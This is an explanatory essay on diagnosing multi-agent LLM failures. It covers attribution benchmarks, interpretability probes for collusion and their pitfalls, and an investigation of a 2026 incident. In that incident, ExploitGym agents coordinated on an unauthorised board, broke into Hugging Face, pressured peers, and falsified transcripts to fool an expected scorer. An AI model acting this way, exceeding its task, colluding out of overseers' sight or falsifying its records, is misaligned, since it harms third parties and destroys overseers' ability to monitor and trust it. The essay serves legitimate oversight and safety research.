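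*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts failures into a taxonomy, MAST, with 14 kinds in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the data cover 1,642 transcripts from seven systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents with private information and adds failures that have no equivalent in MAST, such as agents never discovering another agent's useful ability.

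One reason for the low scores on Who&When is that its logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of its failures from these logs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete inputs, outputs and system descriptions, and it lets an investigator rerun the system. Their most accurate methods used a language-model agent that searches the record:

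| What the investigating agent could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Complete records helped much more than reruns did. The investigating agent also knew the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, accuracy with reruns fell to 60.6% for identifying the agent at fault and 27.6% for identifying the step. Even the best method chose the wrong step in about two-thirds of cases. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a method can also blame the right agent for the wrong one of its steps.

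The scores on TraceElephant and Who&When are not directly comparable, partly because the benchmarks use different rules for assigning blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and a fact-checking agent approves it at step 5. Under Who&When's rule, the decisive error is at step 3 because it came first. Under TraceElephant's rule, the error at step 5 is to blame because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed. TraceElephant's rule relies on the agents' declared roles, so it may assign blame to a checker that never had the information it needed.

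Other methods diagnose failures without asking a general-purpose language model to judge each log. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) adapts a software debugging technique that looks for actions more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, which learns from failures labelled by replaying runs with corrections or by inserting faults. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores each step with a small model. It reports better step accuracy on Who&When than methods based on language models, with 79% less computing time than the fastest of them. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* points out that methods for diagnosing these failures generally ignore which agents can communicate with which, although this determines how an error can spread.

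### Failures with no single culprit

Experts often disagree about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts judged every step in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks that writing code first is equally reasonable. The paper therefore records the share of experts who blame each step instead of choosing a single step to blame.

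They found that language models, when asked several times, gave varied answers that matched the different experts' views well. They conclude that the models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because of the assumption that each failure has one cause. This probably explains part of it, but the gains from complete records on TraceElephant suggest that missing information matters too. Giving several answers also makes it easier to match at least one expert by chance.

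In some failures, no agent has made a mistake. Suppose two agents in the two-door example follow separate coins, and one chooses A while the other chooses B. The round fails because the agents have no shared signal. Yet changing either choice would have saved the round, so both choices meet the test for a decisive error. Blaming the earliest error does not help, because the agents choose at the same moment. Who&When avoids this problem by assuming that only one agent acts at each step.

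Discussions can fail in a similar way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports one case in which criticism from other agents led to a minority view being abandoned, and connects this with research showing that pressure to agree can suppress correct minority views. In another case, agents moved towards the midpoint of their estimates, which does not fit neatly into any MAST category. Each agent may have behaved reasonably by taking the other agents' opinions into account.

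*ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and kinds of failure. This works for a run in which a programmer and a reviewer both made mistakes, but the result is still a list of agents. To test whether the rules of the discussion caused a failure, an observer could run many discussions in which agents see one another's estimates before answering, and many in which they answer independently first. If the failure is much rarer when agents answer independently first, the better remedy is to change the order of the discussion, regardless of which agent spoke last before the group went wrong.

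## What does access to the agents' internals add?

An agent's messages contain only what it writes down. An observer who has the agent's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also record its activations while it reads and writes. These could in principle reveal whether a reviewing agent noticed a fault before approving a colleague's work, but the observer first has to work out what the activations mean, and then how those of several agents relate to each other.

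### Why agents can stay opaque when their weights are available

A model's weights and activations are a large set of unlabelled numbers. The language model Qwen3-32B, for example, passes text through 64 layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers. A network can spread one concept over many numbers and represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has numbers, so a single number may have no clear meaning on its own.

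Some activations may be harder still to interpret. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They separate locating a representation from stating what it means. An investigator might find a pattern, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, yet be unable to say what it represents.

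Pierucci and colleagues argue formally that some ways of grouping an idealised model's internal states have no written description. Written descriptions are finite, so all of them could be put in a numbered list, and a model with infinitely many internal states has more possible groupings than such a list can hold. But a real model has a finite number of states and uses only some of the possible groupings. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can establish whether trained models use distinctions people cannot express, and they sketch how to look for such distinctions.

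Even with better labels, one agent's activations can't always show how a team coordinates. In the two-door example, the first agent's activations, like its saliency map, are the same whether its partner sees the same coin or a separate one.

### Four tools for looking inside trained agents

Poupart and colleagues propose ways to apply four existing tools to teams trained by reinforcement learning. The first is relevance propagation, which starts from an agent's output and divides responsibility for it among the inputs, one layer at a time. Suppose a reviewing agent's score for "approve" is 6, of which 4 comes from units that respond to another agent's message and 2 from units that respond to the code. The method assigns relevance of 4 to the first group and 2 to the second, then divides each share among the units in the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the input.

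The researchers suggest using this to find the parts of a conversation that affected an agent's prediction. It might reveal that a reviewer relies almost entirely on the message "all tests passed". They also suggest adapting it to divide a team's result among its members, because Shapley values take a lot of computation. However, relevance can pass only through a neural network, and the environment that turns actions into rewards usually isn't one. An investigator with a copy of the critic could pass relevance through that instead, but this would explain only the critic's estimate.

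A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Researchers have used probes to find concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games. Poupart and colleagues propose probing every agent in a team throughout training to see when abilities appear or disappear. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the agent may not use it. In the two-door example with a shared coin, the first agent's door always matches the coin, so a probe could predict that door from the second agent's activations even if the second agent never saw it.

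Activation patching can test whether an agent uses the information. An investigator records activations in one run, inserts them into another and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the second agent sees both the coin and the first agent's door. The investigator could take a round in which the first agent chose differently and patch in only the activations that come from the second agent's view of the door. If the second agent then switches doors, it is copying. If it switches only when the investigator replaces the activations from the coin, it is following the coin. Forcing the first agent through the other door would also distinguish these cases, but patching can also show which part of the network carries the information.

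The last tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. An investigator looks at what activates each feature and tries to name it. In a team, one feature might be active when an agent waits for a teammate and another when it hands over work. Poupart and colleagues suggest using such methods to group agents into teams that change during training. They would apply them to the mixing network, which combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team. Like the critic, this network may be unavailable to an outside investigator.

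These are proposals, and the paper contains no new experiments. It cites earlier demonstrations, including the AlphaZero probes and work in which researchers changed an agent's goal by altering its activations. It describes its research directions as speculative. It also warns that post-hoc methods often produce measurements with little predictive power, and that there are no known correct explanations to check the results against.

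### Combining activations into one group score

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on groups of language models. Its benchmark, NARCBench, has four agents in each scenario. In the collusion runs, the researchers secretly told two agents to work together towards a hidden aim and gave them a private channel. In the control runs, all four received honest instructions.

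The training scenarios were 50 committee decisions in 17 fields, such as medical ethics and finance. The researchers recorded activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-32B at the end of each agent's public messages. They then trained a probe to distinguish colluders from honest agents in the same runs. The probe gives each agent a score:

sⱼ = āⱼ · d

Here āⱼ is the list of agent *j*'s activations, averaged over the discussion, and d is the direction that best separates the two groups. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. For an agent with only two activations, 3 and 1, and d = (0.8, 0.6), the score would be 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.

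The researchers compared five ways to turn the four agents' activations into one number for the group. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. For scores of 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0, Peak Suspicion gives 3 and Deception Split gives 2.75 − 0.25 = 2.5. The Asymmetry Probe is another classifier, which uses the split and the scores' average, variance and range. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score, joins their full lists of activations and trains a classifier on a compressed version. Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are.

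They then applied the probe, without retraining, to two unfamiliar settings. One had six kinds of task, including code review, stock promotion and news writing. The other was a blackjack game in which two players shared information through signals hidden in table talk. The results below are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen control run, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

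| Method | Committees | Six other tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Deception Split | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Activation Alignment | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Detection was perfect on committees and much less reliable on the six other tasks. Activation Alignment did worst on those six because collusion made the agents' activations more alike in some tasks and less alike in others. In blackjack, a language model given only the table talk flagged about as many honest games as collusive ones, so the activations contained information that the model did not get from the talk.

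An overseer also needs few false alarms, which AUROC does not measure. A later version of Rose and colleagues' paper tests four models and reports how many collusion runs the methods catch when they wrongly flag 1% of honest runs. On the six other tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38% of collusion runs. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight agents running on Qwen3-32B, AUROC on these tasks ranged from 0.42 to 0.74, depending on the method and the number of colluders.

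### Three pitfalls in testing collusion probes

The colluders in NARCBench received a secret instruction and the honest agents did not, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction rather than the collusion. Rose and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts to reduce this risk. They did not compare the colluders with agents that know about the scheme but take no part in it, and left that for future work.

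*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) made that comparison. It reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, mostly running on Qwen3-14B, and added a second task in which a board reviews code. Besides colluders and ordinary honest agents, it included agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons, agents that openly preferred the colluders' option, and refusers. The refusers received the collusion instruction with a note that they had declined, and then refused in the private channel.

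The first pitfall Mohsin and Rahman found is scoring a run after its outcome is known. In their committee benchmark, collusion counts as successful when every colluder votes for the hidden target. A rule that flags any run with a vote for that target reached an AUROC of 0.990 without examining any activations. Before the vote, the rule found nothing, and the AUROC of two language models that judged the public discussion fell from 0.97 to 0.67. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score runs before the vote and count every attempt at collusion, including the 588 out of 1,000 that failed.

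The second pitfall is mistaking the presence of an instruction for a decision to follow it. A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not distinguish agents that followed an instruction to collude from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of ordinary honest agents.

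They then trained a stronger probe with refusers among its honest examples. It caught 86% of attempts with 1% false alarms and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when they removed the instruction and private messages from the agents' context and recorded activations for the same public messages, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.61. The drop was smaller on code review (to 0.75) and with two other models (to 0.77 and 0.80). Removing text gives the probe inputs unlike its training data, which may explain part of the drop. But the probe also flagged 59% of runs in which the colluders received the instruction and never acted on it, which suggests that it responds partly to the instruction itself.

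The third pitfall arises when comparing the probe with monitors that read only text. The probe's large lead does not show that those monitors analyze text poorly, because the public discussion usually contained little evidence. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Even a classifier given the option each agent publicly supported in each round caught only 5% of attempts. On code review, where the public record was more revealing, the same kind of classifier caught 36%.

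### Is the decision to collude in the activations?

Mohsin and Rahman next gave agents identical prompts and let each decide whether to join the scheme. A probe trained on these choices cannot separate the groups by detecting the instruction, because all the agents received it. It did better than the earlier probe once the researchers removed the instruction:

| Test (AUROC) | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
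|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, instruction present | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Joiners and refusers with identical prompts | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The activations therefore contain some information about the decision. The free-choice probe was still a weak monitor, since its best version caught only 45% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst errors were on honest agents that coordinated in private, so it may respond to private agreement more than to collusion. Training it on more examples did not help.

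In another test, no agent was told to collude. The researchers trained some copies of the model on colluders' replies, and these copies voted for the target in 96% of cases. Both probes distinguished them from copies trained on honest replies (AUROC 0.995 and 0.93), and did nearly as well on public messages written before any colluder had openly supported the target. The probes may have detected a goal that the copies had learned, but they could also have responded to some other trace of the training replies. The usual alarm thresholds failed. The probe trained with refusers flagged every group with a learned goal, but also 21–28% of the control groups. The free-choice probe had no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with a learned goal.

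It is less clear whether probes detect collusion that nobody requested. Both research teams used a task in which two agents accept or reject each other's work and sometimes accept work they could not check properly. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on published runs of this task, while a classifier based on word counts reached 0.89. In Rose and colleagues' own runs, three of the five methods did no better than chance and the best reached 0.73. The agents may have just judged the work badly, so a low score does not necessarily mean the probes missed a plan to collude.

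### From detecting coordination to explaining it

A high group score does not show which outcome the colluders want, how they divide the work or which of them leads. Most of the scoring methods discard the information needed for an explanation. In blackjack, one colluder tracks the cards and the other places the large bets, but Peak Suspicion and Deception Split give the same result if the two agents swap scores.

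Mohsin and Rahman go a step further by naming the suspected colluders without knowing how many there are. For every possible group of suspects C, their method compares the group's average score with everyone else's:

S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|))

Here |C| is the number of suspects and *n* is the number of agents. Suppose five agents score 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Naming one high scorer gives about 2.0, naming both gives 3.3, and adding a third agent gives 2.2, so the method selects the two high scorers. On the committee runs it identified the colluders almost perfectly. But the researchers caution that this mostly reflects who received the instruction, and group membership is only a small part of an agent's role.

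Changing activations gives evidence about causes. Erasing the probe's direction from colluders' activations as they wrote reduced the share of collusion attempts that succeeded from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction did not reduce it. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The direction therefore contributes to successful collusion but is not enough to cause it. The experiment does not show what the direction changes in a colluder, such as how persuasive it is or how well it follows its partner's plan.

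In blackjack, Rose and colleagues came closer to finding where coordination happens. When the card-tracking agent sent a signal, its partner and the honest players read the same words, but the partner's activations scored an average of 0.29, compared with −1.41 for the honest players. The researchers suggest that the partner was decoding the signal. But the partner had also received the collusion instruction, so this comparison has the same weakness as the original probe. A fairer comparison would include a player that knows the code but has refused to use it.

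In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) propose explaining group behaviour in this way through a programme that studies single agents, their interactions and the whole system. For each harmful pattern, such as agents dropping their objections to conform, investigators would look for the components that cause it. They would record the results on a "mechanism card", with evidence that each component matters, a diagram of how information passes between agents, predictions to test and places to intervene.

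Lee and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two agents in a discussion drift towards excluding a group of people from a forum. An investigator finds that one agent has an attention head, a component that moves information between parts of a text, that copies harmful words from the other agent's last message. Weakening this copying prevents the decision. Lee and colleagues support the proposal with studies of single models, in which researchers found and altered activations linked to traits such as toxicity, but they report no experiment on a group of agents.

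### Strategies spread over messages, files and copies

In most language-model teams, agents exchange messages or files rather than activations, and each agent computes new activations from what it reads. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that representations without human equivalents might still spread between agents and be only partly visible in their messages. To support this for a particular team, an investigator would have to change the suspected pattern in one agent and show that a related pattern then changes in the next agent.

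Shared files can also let agents carry out parts of a strategy at different times. In the DeepMind experiment, once an agent had moved on from a false proof in the library, no model was processing that proof until another agent opened it. The 62 agents that never noticed the cheating would have had no trace of it in their activations.

Activations could help answer a narrower question about that experiment, whether an agent that read a false proof understood the trick. The training data for such a probe would need to include agents that understood the trick but refused to use it, such as prover-rho. Otherwise, the probe might not distinguish understanding the trick from deciding to cheat.

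When every agent is a copy of one model, an investigator can train one probe and use it on all of them. A team that mixes models needs a separate probe for each, and a company that offers its model only through an online service may not give outsiders access to the model's activations. Even with copies, a threshold set on one task may not suit another. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committees and code review, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate produced rates of 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. They recommend resetting the threshold using honest runs of the new task.

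An investigator does not always have to save activations during a run, because they can be recomputed closely from the weights and the exact text an agent read and wrote. Mohsin and Rahman let others regenerate about 120 gigabytes of activations this way. Activations contain no independent record of events, which limits what they can add for someone who already has the weights and a complete transcript. Activations are more useful to a monitor that cannot see an agent's instructions, or when an agent has a goal from training that appears in no prompt.

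## How did investigators explain the behaviour of 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The agent proves that it succeeded by submitting a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but from 8 to 13 July about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

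The fullest explanation comes from an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reconstructed what the agents did as a group and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident and blocked even its own researchers from using it, so the investigators could not query it or rerun the incident with it and had to rely on records.

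### Linking messages to agents

The investigators had two main sets of records. The first was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. The investigators identified nearly 6,000 files and about 63,000 separate messages. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' written reasoning.

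The investigators linked the messages to the transcripts because neither set was enough to explain the group's behaviour. The messages are terse and hard to understand without knowing what the writer was working on, and each transcript covers only one agent. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript in sections. For each section, it picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. It also summarised each message and rated, from 1 to 5, how much the reader changed what it was doing. The investigators matched what some agents wrote with what others read to produce a database of about 110,000 messages with their context. This is more than the board contained, mainly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages by purpose into 56 categories.

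The ratings give a rough measure of influence. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of all messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the share was about 90% among the messages rated most important. A high rating means that an agent changed what it was doing after reading a message, though it might have made the same change without it.

The investigators also needed the order of events to work out who followed whom. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators found moments when an agent had seen the real time and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the known times around it. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, which is accurate enough to trace an idea that spread over several hours. But the worst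 estimate was off by about nine hours, and the test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches of a transcript with few known times.

By tracing messages to their writers, the investigators also corrected a mistake about roles. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often on the board, and they at first thought it was a stage of some joint project. They did not learn until their last visit, when they had nearly complete transcripts, that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the group's work.

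### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the board after concluding that its task was impossible. It posted a request for ideas, and 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours. About ten hours after the board began, another agent, whose name OpenAI partly redacted as PHASEONE[big], arrived with the same task and a much larger budget for working on it. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes, and PHASEONE[big] then began assigning work to others.

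Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July. These figures are rough because they compare counts from two different ways of identifying an assignment. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others, so the investigators also followed these chains. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 48%.

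The best evidence that other agents acted on these assignments comes from experiments to find out how the automated scorer worked. Several agents tried these on the morning of 9 July and then largely stopped. The experiments resumed after PHASEONE[big] put a succession of agents in charge of them, and on 11 July one of those agents produced a partial answer with help from about half a dozen others. In other projects, many agents were at work before PHASEONE[big] assigned anything, so its contribution there is harder to judge. The main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face were other agents, including one called JAN183411.

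Some of the agents that PHASEONE[big] put in charge acted as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the group information. One recruit, KAM1196A, agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result could "save hundreds". KAM1196A's reasoning suggests it decided to go ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it did.

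Volunteering was risky. After one volunteer announced a dangerous test and failed to report back, other agents waited about ten minutes, declared the damage permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. The volunteer's transcript ends just after the test. In another case, an agent called off an experiment because several volunteers had gone silent. The investigators found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the agent called it off. The most in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours was four. This is consistent with the experiment having disabled them, although the investigators did not confirm that for each agent.

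The agents also developed shared conventions. They used "HOLD" to ask others not to touch something and "VETO" to block a proposal, and they called the agent in charge of a shared resource its "owner". As with declared roles, an observer has to check whether such conventions affect behaviour. Sometimes they did, as when one agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to data, another vetoed this as deceptive, and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky proposal, received no reply and went ahead. Other agents ignored holds altogether, so terms like "team" and "owner" made the group sound more orderly than it was.

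An accident nearly tested how much the coordinators mattered. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because of some outside process. By then, all eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had classified as the most important coordinators of the attack were no longer running, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The drop could also have happened because many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, or because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. The records cannot separate these causes. Rerunning the episode with only the coordinators removed could separate them, but the main model, a research model, was unavailable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which might therefore have served as a substitute, although models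 of similar size can behave differently.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a general way to work out the flag for any task. They therefore did not need to steal the answers, although the attack alone could reasonably suggest that this was their aim. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Many had tasks that could not be solved that way. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is true of about 30–40% of the target programs.

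OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. Much of the group's strategy was therefore a response to a check that did not exist. Inverse planning, which infers goals from actions, would have inferred the wrong goals if the observer had assumed that the agents knew how OpenAI scored them. The agents' written reasoning showed that they believed a scorer would read their transcripts.

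To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 that did so in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
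| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main aim was to understand the scorer. The counts alone do not establish this, because almost as many agents were looking for solutions or earlier attempts. The conclusion depends more on a further classification of each agent's primary motive, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to see how the scorer had treated them. They did not have time to check the classifications closely.

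The sequence of events supports their conclusion. The agents already had a way to get the flags, and much of their earlier work had gone into making a flag look honestly earned. PHASEONE[big] also seemed to give up on the attack when the agents it had assigned found no link between Hugging Face and the ExploitGym programs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because PHASEONE[big] may have run out of budget; its transcript ends shortly afterwards.

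Only a quarter of the 100 agents showed signs of joining because of an assignment or a division of labour. Coordinators may have organised the attack once agents had joined, but they do not seem to be the reason most agents did so. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part, some perhaps only briefly, and many joined existing work without much deliberation.

Many also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and a few limited what they did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did alert anyone. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, 24 of 100 agents objected to the cheating.

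It is less clear why some agents sacrificed their own tasks. Several described this as helping their peers or the "collective", and the investigators saw very little explicit trading of favours. But many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, because their transcripts already contained a flag they had not earned. One with a very large budget left judged its prospects to be "near zero" and called the sacrifice rational. Agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. A test could give the same request to agents that believe they can still pass and agents that believe they cannot, and compare how many in each group agree.

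### Missing and altered records

To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages, and the likely writer of almost all the others. From this they estimate that they have transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity, and that these transcripts include a little over 90% of the activity itself. Some transcripts end too early, and technical resets erased parts of others. With a sample of 100, a standard calculation shows that the second figure could be between about 86% and 97%.

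An earlier version of this check led OpenAI to provide more transcripts. The first 285 or so came from a search for signs of the intrusion, but Wijk and colleagues found that most of the messages about the attack that they could trace came from agents outside that set. When OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages, it could trace only a quarter to the set. OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board and provided almost 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. Without this larger set, the investigators would have had to explain the group's behaviour from a minority of its members, chosen because they showed signs of an attack.

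Even the larger set leaves out the many agents that never used the board. The investigators write that the agents that tried to cheat, and so came across one another, usually had impossible tasks. This is plausible, but measuring how much an impossible task raised the chance of joining would require transcripts from agents that did not join. The copy of the board is also an incomplete record of the agents' communication. OpenAI estimates that it contains at least 95% of their unauthorised messages on the internal system that hosted the board, a figure the investigators consider reasonable but did not examine carefully. Agents also exchanged some material elsewhere.

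Some of the records are false. Agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to make the recorded actions look legitimate. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain a command or result that does not match what the agent did. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Subtler changes would be harder to detect, and their search missed at least one alteration they knew about, made by PHASEONE10841. They argue that if some agents had altered their records extensively without leaving traces, there should also be cases of intermediate severity, and they found none. They saw no sign that agents had succeeded in rewriting earlier parts of their transcripts, but could not rule it out.

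False records are a particular problem when explaining a group's behaviour, because one agent's record is often the evidence for what another was responding to. In this case, the damage is limited because messages survived on the board separately from the transcripts, so an investigator can compare the two. In its October 2026 post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR argues that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as carefully as other parts of their security.

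### Using AI analysts to read the transcripts

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days on site, so they read selected passages and gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed many further agents. They estimate that running the models through OpenAI's API used about $400,000 in credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were themselves hard to check.

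Much of the evidence came from searches that the investigators call classifier sweeps. For each of 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping peers or evading security checks, GPT-5.6 Sol read every section of every transcript, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance. An AI analyst then read the highest-rated examples and some random ones before writing a summary. The appendices and notes give several indications of how well this worked:

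- A general sweep for deception missed the altered records. The investigators discovered them during follow-up work and then designed a separate sweep to look for more.
- The sweep for agents that thought of alerting people returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine.
- At least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts when the classifier applied narrow criteria. Earlier estimates that used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer were around 50%.
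- The model that sorted messages by purpose could not reliably distinguish attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories.

Two of the 12 sweeps looked for large joint projects and team structures, the topics most relevant to the group's strategy. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis these sweeps produced. Their account of how the agents coordinated therefore relies on the message database, other searches and selected cases, and may omit arrangements that the two sweeps found.

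The analysts also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to a private program, with a description that made the change look innocent. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

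This bias affects some conclusions more than others. It is easy to check the board to see whether an agent posted a given message, but judging how well the group coordinated, or how sincerely an agent wanted to help, depends much more on the analyst's interpretation. Wijk and colleagues warn that their analysts may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident and had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have. In a post archived by The Code, one investigator replies that the team had no strong reason to expect the analysts to sabotage the work, and that it gained a fairly good overall understanding of the agents' reasoning on important topics. That reply addresses deliberate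 sabotage better than sympathy, which could distort a summary without any intent to deceive. Having another company's models analyse a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check for both.

### OpenAI's account and the terms of access

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, and it agrees with the outside investigators on the broad course of events. It describes agents directing messages to one another, sharing tools and resolving conflicts between their actions. To explain their motive, it emphasises that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold material and solutions relevant to their tasks. This is compatible with the investigators' view, because in both accounts the agents were seeking a passing score, but OpenAI's report gives less weight to the scorer. The reports do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI supplied the investigators'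 data and used their findings in its own analysis, although the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

According to OpenAI's report, an agent in a training run left a note on 12 May asking others for a missing file, and other agents began to find such notes the next day. The research model had trained while such exchanges were possible, which could help explain the July board. In the transcripts, PHASEONE10841 seems to work out for itself that it could leave messages for other agents, but it may have been repeating a habit that its training had reinforced. The July records alone cannot settle this, and the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

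People at OpenAI had seen parts of the pattern before the attack. On 27 June, staff linked a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the communication at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

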